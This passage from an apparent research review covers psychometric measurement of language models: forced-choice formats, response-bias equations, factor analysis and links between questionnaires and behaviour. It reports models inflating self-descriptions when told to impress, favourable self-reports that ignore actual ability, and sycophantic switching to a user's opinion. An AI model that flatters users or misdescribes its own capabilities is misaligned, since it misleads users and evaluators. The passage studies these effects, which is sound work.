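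That pair comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026), which measured how much the format helps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated how desirable each available statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. On a separate list of adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with ratings by people. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits, whose desirability differed by an average of 0.03 points. In some pairs, both statements are almost equally undesirable, such as "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

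Respondents chose a number from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is). Simply counting how often a respondent prefers each trait would not work, because every point for one trait is a point lost by another. All respondents would have the same total, and one who was high on everything would look like one who was low on everything. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which the answer depends on a difference:

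preference for the right statement = (a_R × θ_R − a_L × θ_L) / √2

Here θ is the respondent's level of the trait that a statement measures, and a is how strongly the statement reflects that trait (negative for reverse-keyed statements). If the wish to look good makes both statements more attractive by the same amount, the subtraction removes that effect.

The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered questions in both rating and forced-choice formats. The instructions were to be as honest as possible in one condition and to make a really good impression in the other. The researchers measured faking as the average change between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the changes. This gave 45 results for each format, one for each combination of the nine models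 and five traits.

All 45 rating results shifted significantly in the desirable direction. With forced choice, faking fell in every model, and only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The other 41 were not necessarily zero. With 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, a shift had to reach roughly 0.5 on this measure to count as significant, and Okada and colleagues regard anything above 0.2 as more than negligible.

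However, under honest instructions, forced-choice scores generally correlated less well with the assigned traits than ratings did, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. Part of this difference may arise because the models gave 60 ratings but made only 30 choices. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings when honest answers are likely and the aim is to recover an assigned personality, and forced choice when the context encourages socially desirable answers.

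Their experiment shows that forced choice makes it hard to fake answers on instruction. But nobody told GPT-4 to make a good impression in Salecha and colleagues' study, and a habit from training may work differently. The statements are also matched on what people admire in an adult, whereas developers may have trained an assistant to value respect for others well above staying calm. The assistant's choice between the two statements could then still reflect training, even though they are equally desirable in a person.

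Forced-choice questions also need checks for position bias. Li, Shi and their co-authors had models rank statements in groups of three, presented each group in all six possible orders, and calculated how often a model kept the same preference between two statements. A model that always ranked the statements in the order shown would score 0.50, and one that ranked them at random would score about 0.66. The six models scored between 0.78 and 0.93, so position had some influence but did not decide most of the choices.

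To measure self-efficacy with a forced-choice question, a researcher could pair "I can always manage to solve difficult problems if I try hard enough" with an equally admirable statement about kindness. A model that selected statements only for how admirable they sound would favour neither. A preference for the first would mean that the model describes itself as more capable than kind, but it could still be bad at both. Forced choice can remove some of the flattery from a self-description, but it doesn't test whether the description matches the model's performance.

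### Stable scores and fixed styles

When a model's score changes with the format, at least one of the scores is a poor measure of the model's stable qualities. A score that stays the same may still be a poor measure, because a trained way of answering can be as stable as a trait. In Salecha and colleagues' study, the items for each trait had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8, even though GPT-4's scores depended heavily on how many items it was given. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' personality scores barely varied between repetitions and that neuroticism was low to moderate in all of them. Either a calm disposition or a habit of denying distress would produce that result.

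Tosato, Lemay and their co-authors found that when larger models answered as assistants, their personality scores were both more stable and more socially desirable. Greater stability alone therefore does not show that questionnaires work better on larger models, since the scores might just reflect more thorough training in how an assistant should describe itself.

Suppose developers have trained a model to describe itself as good at solving problems. It agrees with the self-efficacy item however the item is worded and wherever it appears in the questionnaire. It chooses "exactly true" wherever that option is listed, and it rejects the statement that it usually fails to solve difficult problems. Its score would be the same in all these formats whether it solved 90% of difficult problems or 10%.

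## Statistical models that separate item content from answering habits

If a questionnaire has enough reverse-keyed items, a researcher can use the ratings to estimate how much of a score comes from an answering habit and how much from the content of the items. Changing the questionnaire's format can reveal the habit but doesn't provide these estimates. Meyer and colleagues estimated both for 56 models and attributed most of the differences between the models' personality scores to directional response bias.

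### An equation for trait and bias

Their equation for a single rating is:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying, k, is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias, b, is positive if the respondent leans towards high numbers and negative if it leans towards low ones. The noise, ε, varies from item to item.

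For a forward-keyed item, the midpoint cancels out and the expected rating is θ + b. For a reverse-keyed item, it is 2m − θ + b. A higher trait level therefore raises one kind of rating and lowers the other, while a bias moves both in the same direction. If F is a respondent's average rating on the forward-keyed items and R is its average on the reverse-keyed ones, before any rescoring, then:

estimated trait = m + (F − R) / 2

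estimated bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model gives an average of 4.2 to items such as "I worry about things" and 3.8 to items such as "I keep my cool". Its estimated neuroticism is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, close to the middle of the scale. Its estimated bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0, or one point towards the high end. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report 4.2 and call the model anxious, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would rescore them as 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and call it calm.

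The gap between those two scores is always twice the bias, so whoever chooses the items can determine the resulting profile. Meyer and colleagues calculated both scores for every model and found larger gaps than in the average person, even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

The General Self-Efficacy Scale has only forward-keyed items, so these formulas do not apply to it. Grok 4's total of 31 is an average of 3.1 per item, on a scale whose midpoint is 2.5. The ten ratings fit a trait of 3.1 with no bias and a trait of 2.1 with a bias of +1.0 equally well.

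### Bias as a share of the differences between models

The same equation can show what makes a group of respondents differ. Suppose trait and bias are independent across respondents, with variances σθ² and σb². If each average covers enough items for the noise to be negligible, F and R both have a variance of σθ² + σb², and their covariance is σb² − σθ². The correlation between them is therefore:

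ρ = (σb² − σθ²) / (σb² + σθ²)

Rearranging this gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = σb² / (σθ² + σb²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

The bias share ranges from zero, when respondents differ only in the trait (ρ = −1), to 100%, when they differ only in bias (ρ = +1).

Meyer and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five inventory in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people who had taken it earlier. The table shows the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages, with and without the five models that gave the same number to every item.

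| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

People who agreed more with "I worry about things" agreed less with "I keep my cool", whereas models that agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other. The bias share was 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people. Excluding the five uniform responders would lower the models' share to about 78–87%.

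These figures describe differences between respondents, so they don't mean that bias makes up 81–90% of any particular model's score. If a group of models had a standard deviation of 0.2 for the trait and 0.5 for bias, bias would account for 0.25/0.29, or 86%, of the variance. In a group of people with standard deviations of 0.6 for the trait and 0.25 for bias, it would account for 15%. The models' biases in this example are only twice as spread out as the people's, and much of the contrast arises because the models hardly differ in the trait. The real panel had a similar pattern, with estimated traits clustered near the midpoint and biases spread out on both sides of zero, as one would expect if developers train their assistants towards much the same character.

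The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, were less biased than the 46 open ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' median bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly double on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people, which made both groups of models look more biased than humans on every trait. But in an average of thousands of people, those who tend to agree with items offset those who tend to disagree, so the median person seems a fairer comparison.

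Among the open models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, larger models were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and bias was only −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant for any trait.

### Internal consistency and reverse-keyed items

Bias can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 scales and tasks about risk. For each one, they rescored the reverse-keyed items and calculated the average correlation between items. Among models, this average fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 across the instruments, compared with −0.41 among people.

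On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96. Most psychologists would take those alphas as a sign of a well-made scale. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52.

This follows from the equation. After rescoring, a forward-keyed item reflects θ + b and a reverse-keyed item reflects θ − b. The covariance of two items is therefore σθ² + σb² if they have the same keying and σθ² − σb² if they have opposite keying. A balanced ten-item scale has 20 same-keyed pairs and 25 opposite-keyed pairs, so the bias terms nearly cancel, leaving mostly trait variance. If the respondents hardly differ in the trait, the consistency disappears. A strong bias can make alpha negative, because there are slightly more opposite-keyed pairs.

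A ten-item scale with no reverse-keyed items and an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 would have an alpha of 0.94. The alphas of 0.785 to 0.915 that Jackson and colleagues found for the General Self-Efficacy Scale could therefore come from differences in bias alone.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions, varying whether earlier items were visible, whether they used written answers or token probabilities, and the direction of the response scale. The correlation between reverse-keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 and was similar for smaller and larger models. But they ran the proprietary models only in the standard condition, so these checks apply only to the open models.

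They also tested whether the models had misread negations. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contained negations changed the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages by at most 0.08, so misreading negations is not the main reason that models agree with opposite statements.

### Bias in choices between options

A behavioural task can have the same fault. If a model chooses between a safe and a risky lottery, and the risky one is always option B, a preference for the letter B will look like a preference for risk. If the risky lottery is sometimes A and sometimes B, the preference for B cancels out, just as yea-saying does on a balanced questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' apparent consistency also disappeared on tasks balanced in this way. Average bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30).

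In one of their choice tasks, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model with this pattern of preferences would pick the same position both times, and the analysis would wrongly count the pattern as bias.

In a recent benchmark of cultural values, a habit of choosing the second option could be mistaken for support for a value. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models short scenarios with two reasonable courses of action, one of which counted towards a value such as autonomy. The researchers could identify the counted option from its wording in 141 items, and it was option 2 in 129 of them. They did not swap the options in the main study. A pilot had found no substantial order effects, but its records did not include the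 number of items, the models or the size of the effects.

Didenko and colleagues found that the models' rankings stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. A model that tended to pick option 2 regardless of its content would also have kept its rank, because the order of the options never changed. The researchers recognise that such a preference would shift a model's scores, and they plan to rerun some models with the options swapped. They point out that Meyer and colleagues' statistics don't suit the items in their own study, which have no midpoint and no true reversals, but the options can be swapped without either.

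For questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half the items, which would be much easier than writing reversed statements. They had not tested this method. Reversing the scale should expose a preference for high numbers or for a position in the list, but not a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

### Possible causes of the bias

Random noise is an unlikely cause, because each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, especially across similar instruments. Meyer and colleagues also doubt that assistant training is responsible, since the models were not all biased in the same direction.

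Training could instead have taught the models to give socially desirable answers, but this equation counts those answers as trait. A model trained to appear calm might rate "I worry about things" at 1 and "I keep my cool" at 5. Its estimated neuroticism is 3 + (1 − 5)/2 = 1, and its estimated bias is zero. If some models shift their answers this way more than others, the difference adds to the trait variance, so even the 10–19% of variance attributed to traits may partly reflect social desirability. If all models shift their answers equally, the effect drops out of the calculation, because a shift common to all models doesn't change correlations across them.

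The argument from two-sided bias is inconclusive, because different training could bias models in different directions. A model that has learned to deny human qualities might rate both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" at 1, which gives an estimated bias of −2, the most extreme nay-saying possible. A model that has learned to be accommodating might have a positive bias.

There is some evidence that models differ in this respect. Plisiecki and colleagues analysed 45 questionnaires and found that models scoring higher on the main dimension agreed more with items about emotional overwhelm, but less with items about impulsivity and loneliness. A pure preference for high numbers would have moved agreement with all these items in the same direction. However, people's ratings of the items' content, including inner life and social desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how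 items related to this dimension, so other causes, including directional bias, could explain much of the rest. Denying human qualities also can't explain a preference for option B in a lottery.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had earlier suggested that training might be the cause, because the people who rate replies during training may prefer models that agree with them. Their measure of agreement is twice Meyer and colleagues' b, so their results convert to a b of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency to agree than 89% of about a million people who had taken the same questionnaire online. All three models tended to agree, but three are too few to show whether others tend to disagree.

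### Single-item prompts, temperature and small models

Meyer and colleagues normally presented each item in a new conversation. Salecha and colleagues had found that models describe themselves more favourably when they see many items at once. The two studies measured different things, so they do not necessarily disagree about which response style matters most. The shift that Salecha and colleagues found went in the same direction in every model. If it were also the same size in every model, it would change the average trait score but not the correlations between models.

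Single-item prompts cannot fully explain the directional bias, since Meyer and colleagues still found the link between reverse-keying and consistency when earlier items were visible. But they may help explain why the estimated traits clustered near the midpoint. In Salecha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's scores were closer to the midpoint with one item per prompt than with 20. Larger and newer models shifted more, so showing many items together could widen the differences between models' estimated traits and lower the bias share, although part of the added trait variance would come from models describing themselves too favourably.

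The researchers also set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. This can turn a slight preference into a large bias. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a rating of 4, 0.35 to a 3 and 0.25 to a 2, whatever the item says. Sampled answers would average 3.15, a bias of +0.15. At temperature zero, the model answers 4 every time, a bias of +1.0. Meyer and colleagues think sampling probably wouldn't change their results much because the effects are large. The link between reverse-keying and consistency held when they used token probabilities, which is somewhat reassuring, but the 81–90% shares come from written answers at temperature zero.

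The study's biggest limitation is probably its choice of models. Half the open models had at most 7.5 billion parameters, and there were only ten proprietary models, which included the strongest systems. The correlations for those ten were positive but weaker. With so few models, an observed correlation of +0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to +0.8. The study is strong evidence against comparing small open models on unbalanced questionnaires, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of the bias share for the most capable models.

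The equation also leaves out other response styles. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of zero, so it looks like an unbiased respondent with an average personality.

### Stable differences that remain after removing bias

If most of the differences between questionnaire scores are bias, models might have no individual character. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for individual character in a much larger set of ratings. They had ten open models rate 107,083 words, rather than themselves, on 14 scales, such as how exciting, funny, concrete or masculine each word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings.

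They divided each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + consensus about the word + the model's bias + the model's own view of the word + noise

Suppose the average rating for masculinity is 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Models on average rate "engine" 1.0 higher than that, and one particular model rates every word 0.5 too high. If that model gives "engine" a 6.0, the remaining 0.5 is specific to how it rates that word. The five repetitions let researchers separate such differences from noise. Kriegmair and Wulff call the consensus about a word "trait", which is different from the trait in Meyer and colleagues' equation.

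On average, the models' own views accounted for 16.9% of the variance, consensus for 32.1%, and bias and noise for the rest. The share from the models' own views ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for masculinity. In simulated data without such views, it never exceeded 0.033%.

Part of the 16.9% could still be response style. The method removes a constant tendency towards high or low numbers, but a model that exaggerates every judgement would rate masculine words too high and feminine words too low, and the equation cannot separate that from the model's own view. A second test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13, and then from those of the other models. The model's own ratings explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variance as the other models'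 ratings did. If the models were only exaggerating the consensus, they would all deviate in similar patterns, and the other models' ratings should predict a model's deviations about as well as its own ratings do.

Models therefore differ in stable ways that directional bias can't explain. But a model's view of the word "engine" isn't a self-description or a disposition to act, and the researchers leave open whether these differences predict anything about behaviour.

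### Factor structure and measurement invariance

The analysis so far has treated one trait at a time, but a personality questionnaire also relies on a particular pattern among its items. Factor analysis identifies a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. Each item has a loading on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between the two. In human answers to a Big Five questionnaire, items about talking to strangers load mainly on one factor and items about worrying on another. Reverse-keyed items load on the same factor as the others for their trait, but with the opposite sign.

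In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor and set the other loadings to zero. They then check how closely this model reproduces the observed correlations. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

Differences in directional bias disturb the pattern because they make raw ratings of all items rise and fall together, regardless of trait. After rescoring, forward-keyed items tend to group with one another, as do reverse-keyed items.

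Measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues asked for in their position paper on human tests, comes in degrees:

| Level | What must match between people and models | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items group together | Treating the factors as similar |
| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | Comparing how scores relate to other measures |
| Scalar | Also the expected rating at a given trait level | Comparing a model's average with a human norm |
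| Strict | Also the amount of noise in each item | Treating the items as equally precise in both groups |

A model that rated every item one point too high would fail scalar invariance even if its loadings matched people's. Invariance can also fail between languages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a study in which translating the same items changed models' scores by 5–20%.

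In 2023, Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 personas. None of the models reproduced the five groups of items, whether each prompt contained a single item alone or also included the model's earlier answers. With single items, the alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, which looks acceptable, but the CFI for the five-factor model was only 0.53 for GPT-4, 0.29 for Llama 2 and 0.24 for GPT-3.5. Alpha assumes that the items of a scale reflect one factor equally well, so it means little when the factor model fits this badly.

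Human data did not fit well either, with a comparable CFI of 0.71 on a similar questionnaire. A more detailed model of each trait, with three sub-factors and an extra factor for the tendency to agree, fits human answers to the 60-item questionnaire acceptably or nearly so. When Sühr and colleagues tried it on the language models' answers, the calculation never reached a solution. A hundred questionnaires is a small sample for such a complex model, so this failure is weaker evidence than the missing groups of items.

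Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, compared about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models with answers from 365 people. Each prompt to the models contained both a 60-item personality questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the personality questionnaire, the confirmatory analysis produced impossible values for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. In an exploratory analysis, the largest factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whereas people's answers grouped mostly by trait. For these two models, an item's keying therefore mattered more than its content, even though all the items were in the same prompt.

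Total scores alone would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadism, which might have alarmed someone assessing its safety. But its scores for honesty and humility rose with its scores for all four dark traits, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations are negative. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as expected, so a researcher who looked only at total scores might have declared the questionnaire valid for that model.

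Part of this failure has a simpler explanation. Only the temperature and the random choice of tokens changed between the 400 sets of answers. If one person took a questionnaire 400 times, the small differences between attempts would probably not form the same factors as differences between 400 people. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats a model as a population, and that it could not estimate factors properly if a model is more like an individual.

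Some researchers consider these tests too strict. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that human samples often fail them too, so the tests are a poor way to judge simulated personalities. Didenko and colleagues describe a similar dispute in research on cultural values, where the creator of a widely used index rejects strict invariance as a requirement. The objection is reasonable for fixed thresholds such as 0.95, which the human data also missed, but it doesn't explain why items grouped by keying in the GPT models' data and by trait in the human data.

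Models' answers sometimes group in the same way as people's. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models received information about real people and answered a Big Five questionnaire in their place. Gemma-4-31B-it's answers generally showed the human grouping, but those of DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus often did so only after the researchers removed items, many of them reverse-keyed. This similarity in grouping, called configural invariance, is not enough for comparing scores with human norms. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, reports that a method for inferring values from models' free writing largely reproduced the structure that psychologists expect, while questionnaires about values did not.

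### Why one study found valid personality scores

Serapio-García and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion using the same 300-item inventory as Meyer and colleagues. For the best models they tested, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, alpha was at least 0.95 on all five traits. Because the inventory is balanced, directional bias cannot explain such high values. Yet Meyer and colleagues found almost no consistency when they compared models on balanced instruments.

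The difference lies mainly in what varied between respondents.

| Source | Respondents | What differed between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models, one set of answers each | The model | Mostly bias |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 sets of answers per model | Temperature and random sampling | Items grouped by keying |
| Sühr and colleagues (2023) | 100 sets of answers per model | The persona | High alphas, but no clear five factors |
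| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 sets of answers per model | The persona and the wording of the instructions | High alphas and agreement between inventories |

When one model plays many people, its bias may be about the same in every role, while the trait changes with the biography. Suppose the model always answers half a point too high and plays characters whose extraversion ranges from 2 to 4. Its averages range from 2.5 to 4.5 on forward-keyed items and from 4.5 down to 2.5 on reverse-keyed items. The correlation between the two averages is −1 and the bias share is zero, although the model is biased in every role. Across 56 models in their default state, the traits are similar and the biases differ, so the same equation gives a positive correlation.

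Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study of simulated employees supports this explanation because the models' answers to reverse-keyed items followed the human pattern when each model played many different people.

The favourable result and the 2023 failure are harder to reconcile in this way, because both studies used personas and two of the models were similar. One difference is that Serapio-García and colleagues mainly examined total scores. On average, GPT-4o's scores for a trait on one inventory correlated at 0.90 with its scores for the same trait on another. Sühr and colleagues applied a more demanding test by examining whether individual items formed the right groups. They also used 60 items instead of 300, and longer tests tend to be more reliable.

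Serapio-García and colleagues did not rely on factor analysis, partly because their 1,250 sets of answers came from only 50 biographies, repeated with different instructions. This repetition also means that their correlations rest on something closer to 50 independent respondents than 1,250, though a correlation of 0.90 would still be convincing with 50.

The results of an exploratory factor analysis fall between the two positions. More than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral. The factors also did not always match the questionnaire's own scores. For extraversion, the factor and the questionnaire score correlated at 0.41 in GPT-4o and 0.19 in Llama 2-Chat 70B.

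The five traits were also less distinct than they should be. The published figures imply an average absolute correlation between non-matching traits of about 0.42 for GPT-4o and about 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the biographies describe happy people with hobbies and families, while others describe people who blame others or treat a partner badly. If the models mostly responded to how likeable each person sounded, their answers on all five traits would move together, and correlations between two inventories would be high even without five separate traits.

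The favourable evidence best supports the view that questionnaires measure a capability. A model that receives a short biography and then answers hundreds of items consistently, including the reversed ones, has kept to a role and understood the statements. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that this depends on the same abilities as following instructions and understanding language. A model could do this very well and still have no stable personality when nobody assigns it a role.

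## Questionnaire scores compared with behavioural tasks

Researchers can check a questionnaire about dispositions directly by giving the model a choice and recording what it does. A model that rates itself as cautious should take fewer risks in a game, and one that rates itself as independent should keep its opinion when a user disagrees. Unlike a capability test, a behavioural task doesn't need a right answer, but researchers do need some reason to think that the choice reflects the disposition and little else.

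### Four tasks borrowed from psychology

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted four tasks that psychologists use with people. Kocielnik and colleagues reused the tasks in 2026 with small changes.

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. Of 32 face-down cards, most earn points and one or more are loss cards. The model is given the number of loss cards and the value of each kind of card, then chooses how many cards to turn over. In the 2026 version, turning over one loss card erases the round's gains and adds a penalty. A model that turns over more cards on average gets a higher risk score.

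The sycophancy task is based on Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people heard others give an answer before giving their own. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then sees the dilemma again with a user's opinion that contradicts its first answer. Its score is the share of dilemmas on which it switches to the user's answer.

In the honesty task, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then rates its confidence again after being shown the question and its answer. One score measures how well the first ratings match the model's accuracy, and the other measures how closely the first and second ratings agree.

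The implicit bias task uses word association. The model receives a list of words, such as "peace", "violence", "gentle" and "hostile", and must assign one of two groups, such as Black or White, to each word. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

### The size of the link in people

Kocielnik and colleagues give human benchmarks of about 0.20 for broad traits and 0.47 for stated intentions. The figure for traits is lower because a broad trait covers too many situations to predict behaviour well in any one of them. An agreeable person may let friends choose the restaurant but refuse to compromise on a moral question. A stated intention concerns a particular action in a particular setting, so it is less affected by this variation.

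A study needs about 194 independent respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and about 33 for a correlation of 0.47. The studies in this section tested between 11 and 13 models. To compensate, two of them tested each model many times under slightly different settings, but this shows whether a model behaves differently on runs where it also rates itself differently. The human benchmarks describe differences between people, so the equivalent for models would be whether those with higher self-ratings behave differently from those with lower ones.

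### Broad traits and task behaviour

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model took a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals), then did four behavioural tasks that gave five scores. They repeated everything 27 times per model, varying the temperature and the system prompt (a general instruction before the conversation). They then tested whether each trait predicted each task score, and whether the relationship ran in the same direction as in people. For example, agreeable people conform more, and people with good self-regulation take fewer risks.

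About 24% of these associations were statistically significant. That is well above the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, but many of a model's 27 runs were probably near-duplicates of each other, which inflates the number of significant results. Of the significant associations, 52% went in the human direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The published breakdown implies roughly 85 significant associations, so the true share in the human direction could be anywhere between about 41% and 63%.

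The larger models did somewhat better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human direction on 64% of associations, GPT-4o on 68% and Qwen3-235B on 82%, although only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. The overall figures can hide large differences between small and large models. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with less sycophancy in the six small models but with more in the six large ones, as in people. Both results were significant, but they nearly cancelled out when the researchers analysed all 12 models together.

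There is a problem with the ratings themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues later gave the Big Five questionnaire twice under identical settings, in separate conversations, and checked whether a model's higher and lower scores recurred. They mostly did not. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.01 for openness and at most 0.10 for any trait. Random error in a questionnaire shrinks its correlation with anything else:

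observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the task)

With a questionnaire reliability of 0.10 and a perfectly reliable task, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.06. A model's Big Five scores vary from run to run mostly by chance, so they could hardly have predicted its behaviour in a different conversation. The near-50% result is therefore weaker evidence against questionnaires than it looks. It shows that small fluctuations in one model's ratings do little to predict its behaviour, but larger differences between models could still be predictive.

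Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise does not explain why the Big Five failed to predict behaviour in their study, because Cronbach's alpha reached human levels when the models played characters. But a score can have a high alpha and still change from one conversation to the next. Only openness became properly repeatable when the models played characters, with a correlation of 0.61 between conversations. In that condition, when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, openness correlated with risk-taking at 0.21, which is in the expected direction and about as strong as the correlations found in people. It did not predict honesty (−0.08) and barely predicted implicit bias (0.09).

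The study also compared the averages of its 11 models, which is closer to how human studies compare people. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as expected. Models with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the pattern in people. The other six combinations of trait and task showed no significant relationship, so this comparison of 11 models is largely inconclusive.

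### Personas that change the ratings

Deliberately changing a model's self-description avoids the problem of small fluctuations. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, using three published ways of writing such a persona. They then fitted a regression to predict from a run's scores whether the model had received the persona. For self-rated agreeableness, the coefficient β was 3.95, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of having received the persona by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by 1.03.

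The contrast is less clear than it appears from the second figure, because β for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three wordings of the persona, and the highest value was highly significant. That value is a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the change in the ratings, but the link between agreeableness and any one behaviour is weak in people too. A second persona, built around self-regulation, raised self-rated self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking under any of the three wordings.

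*The Personality Illusion* appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference abstract keeps the same conclusions and describes the effect of personas on behaviour as "little or inconsistent", which fits the three results better than the single figure of 0.03 does. Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas also changed the social media posts a model wrote, so their effects are not always limited to questionnaire answers. A yes-or-no verdict on a moral dilemma may give a persona less opportunity to influence the response.

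### Scales for sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues compared models with one another, as studies of people compare respondents. They gave three established questionnaires to 13 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. The questionnaires were the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much a person values care, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity.

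Reliability depended on what was changed in the prompt. GPT-5 reworded every item, two researchers corrected the rewordings, and 150 people in the United States answered both versions. Most models were about as consistent across the two versions as these people were. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left at least three quarters of most models' answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism scale stayed the same, as did 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the racism scale.

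Scores on the different questionnaires did correlate with each other as psychologists would expect. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.53). Models that valued authority more scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need protecting (0.43), and those that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.28). With only 13 models, none of these correlations is significant on its own. The correlation between sexism and racism scores could also come from a single habit, because a model that firmly rejects any prejudiced statement will score low on both scales.

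Jung and colleagues then tested the models on tasks closer to ordinary use. The models wrote reference letters for male and female job candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving to large American cities, and gave advice on everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers measured sexist language in the letters, compared how well-off the recommended neighbourhoods were, and used GPT-4o to judge how far the advice followed each moral value.

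No questionnaire predicted the matching behaviour. The correlations for the moral values were negative or weakly positive, while those for sexism and racism were moderately to strongly negative. The models that rejected racist statements most firmly tended to steer Black and white users towards the most unequal neighbourhoods. Within a family, larger models generally had lower racism scores and more unequal recommendations.

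One explanation from Jung and colleagues is that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a response learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The low score would then reflect a trained response style. The study did not test this directly, and model size is another possible explanation. A larger model can probably identify prosperous neighbourhoods more accurately, so it has more scope to treat users differently. A small model that names neighbourhoods almost at random would look fair. If larger models are also better trained to reject prejudiced statements, size alone could produce the negative correlation.

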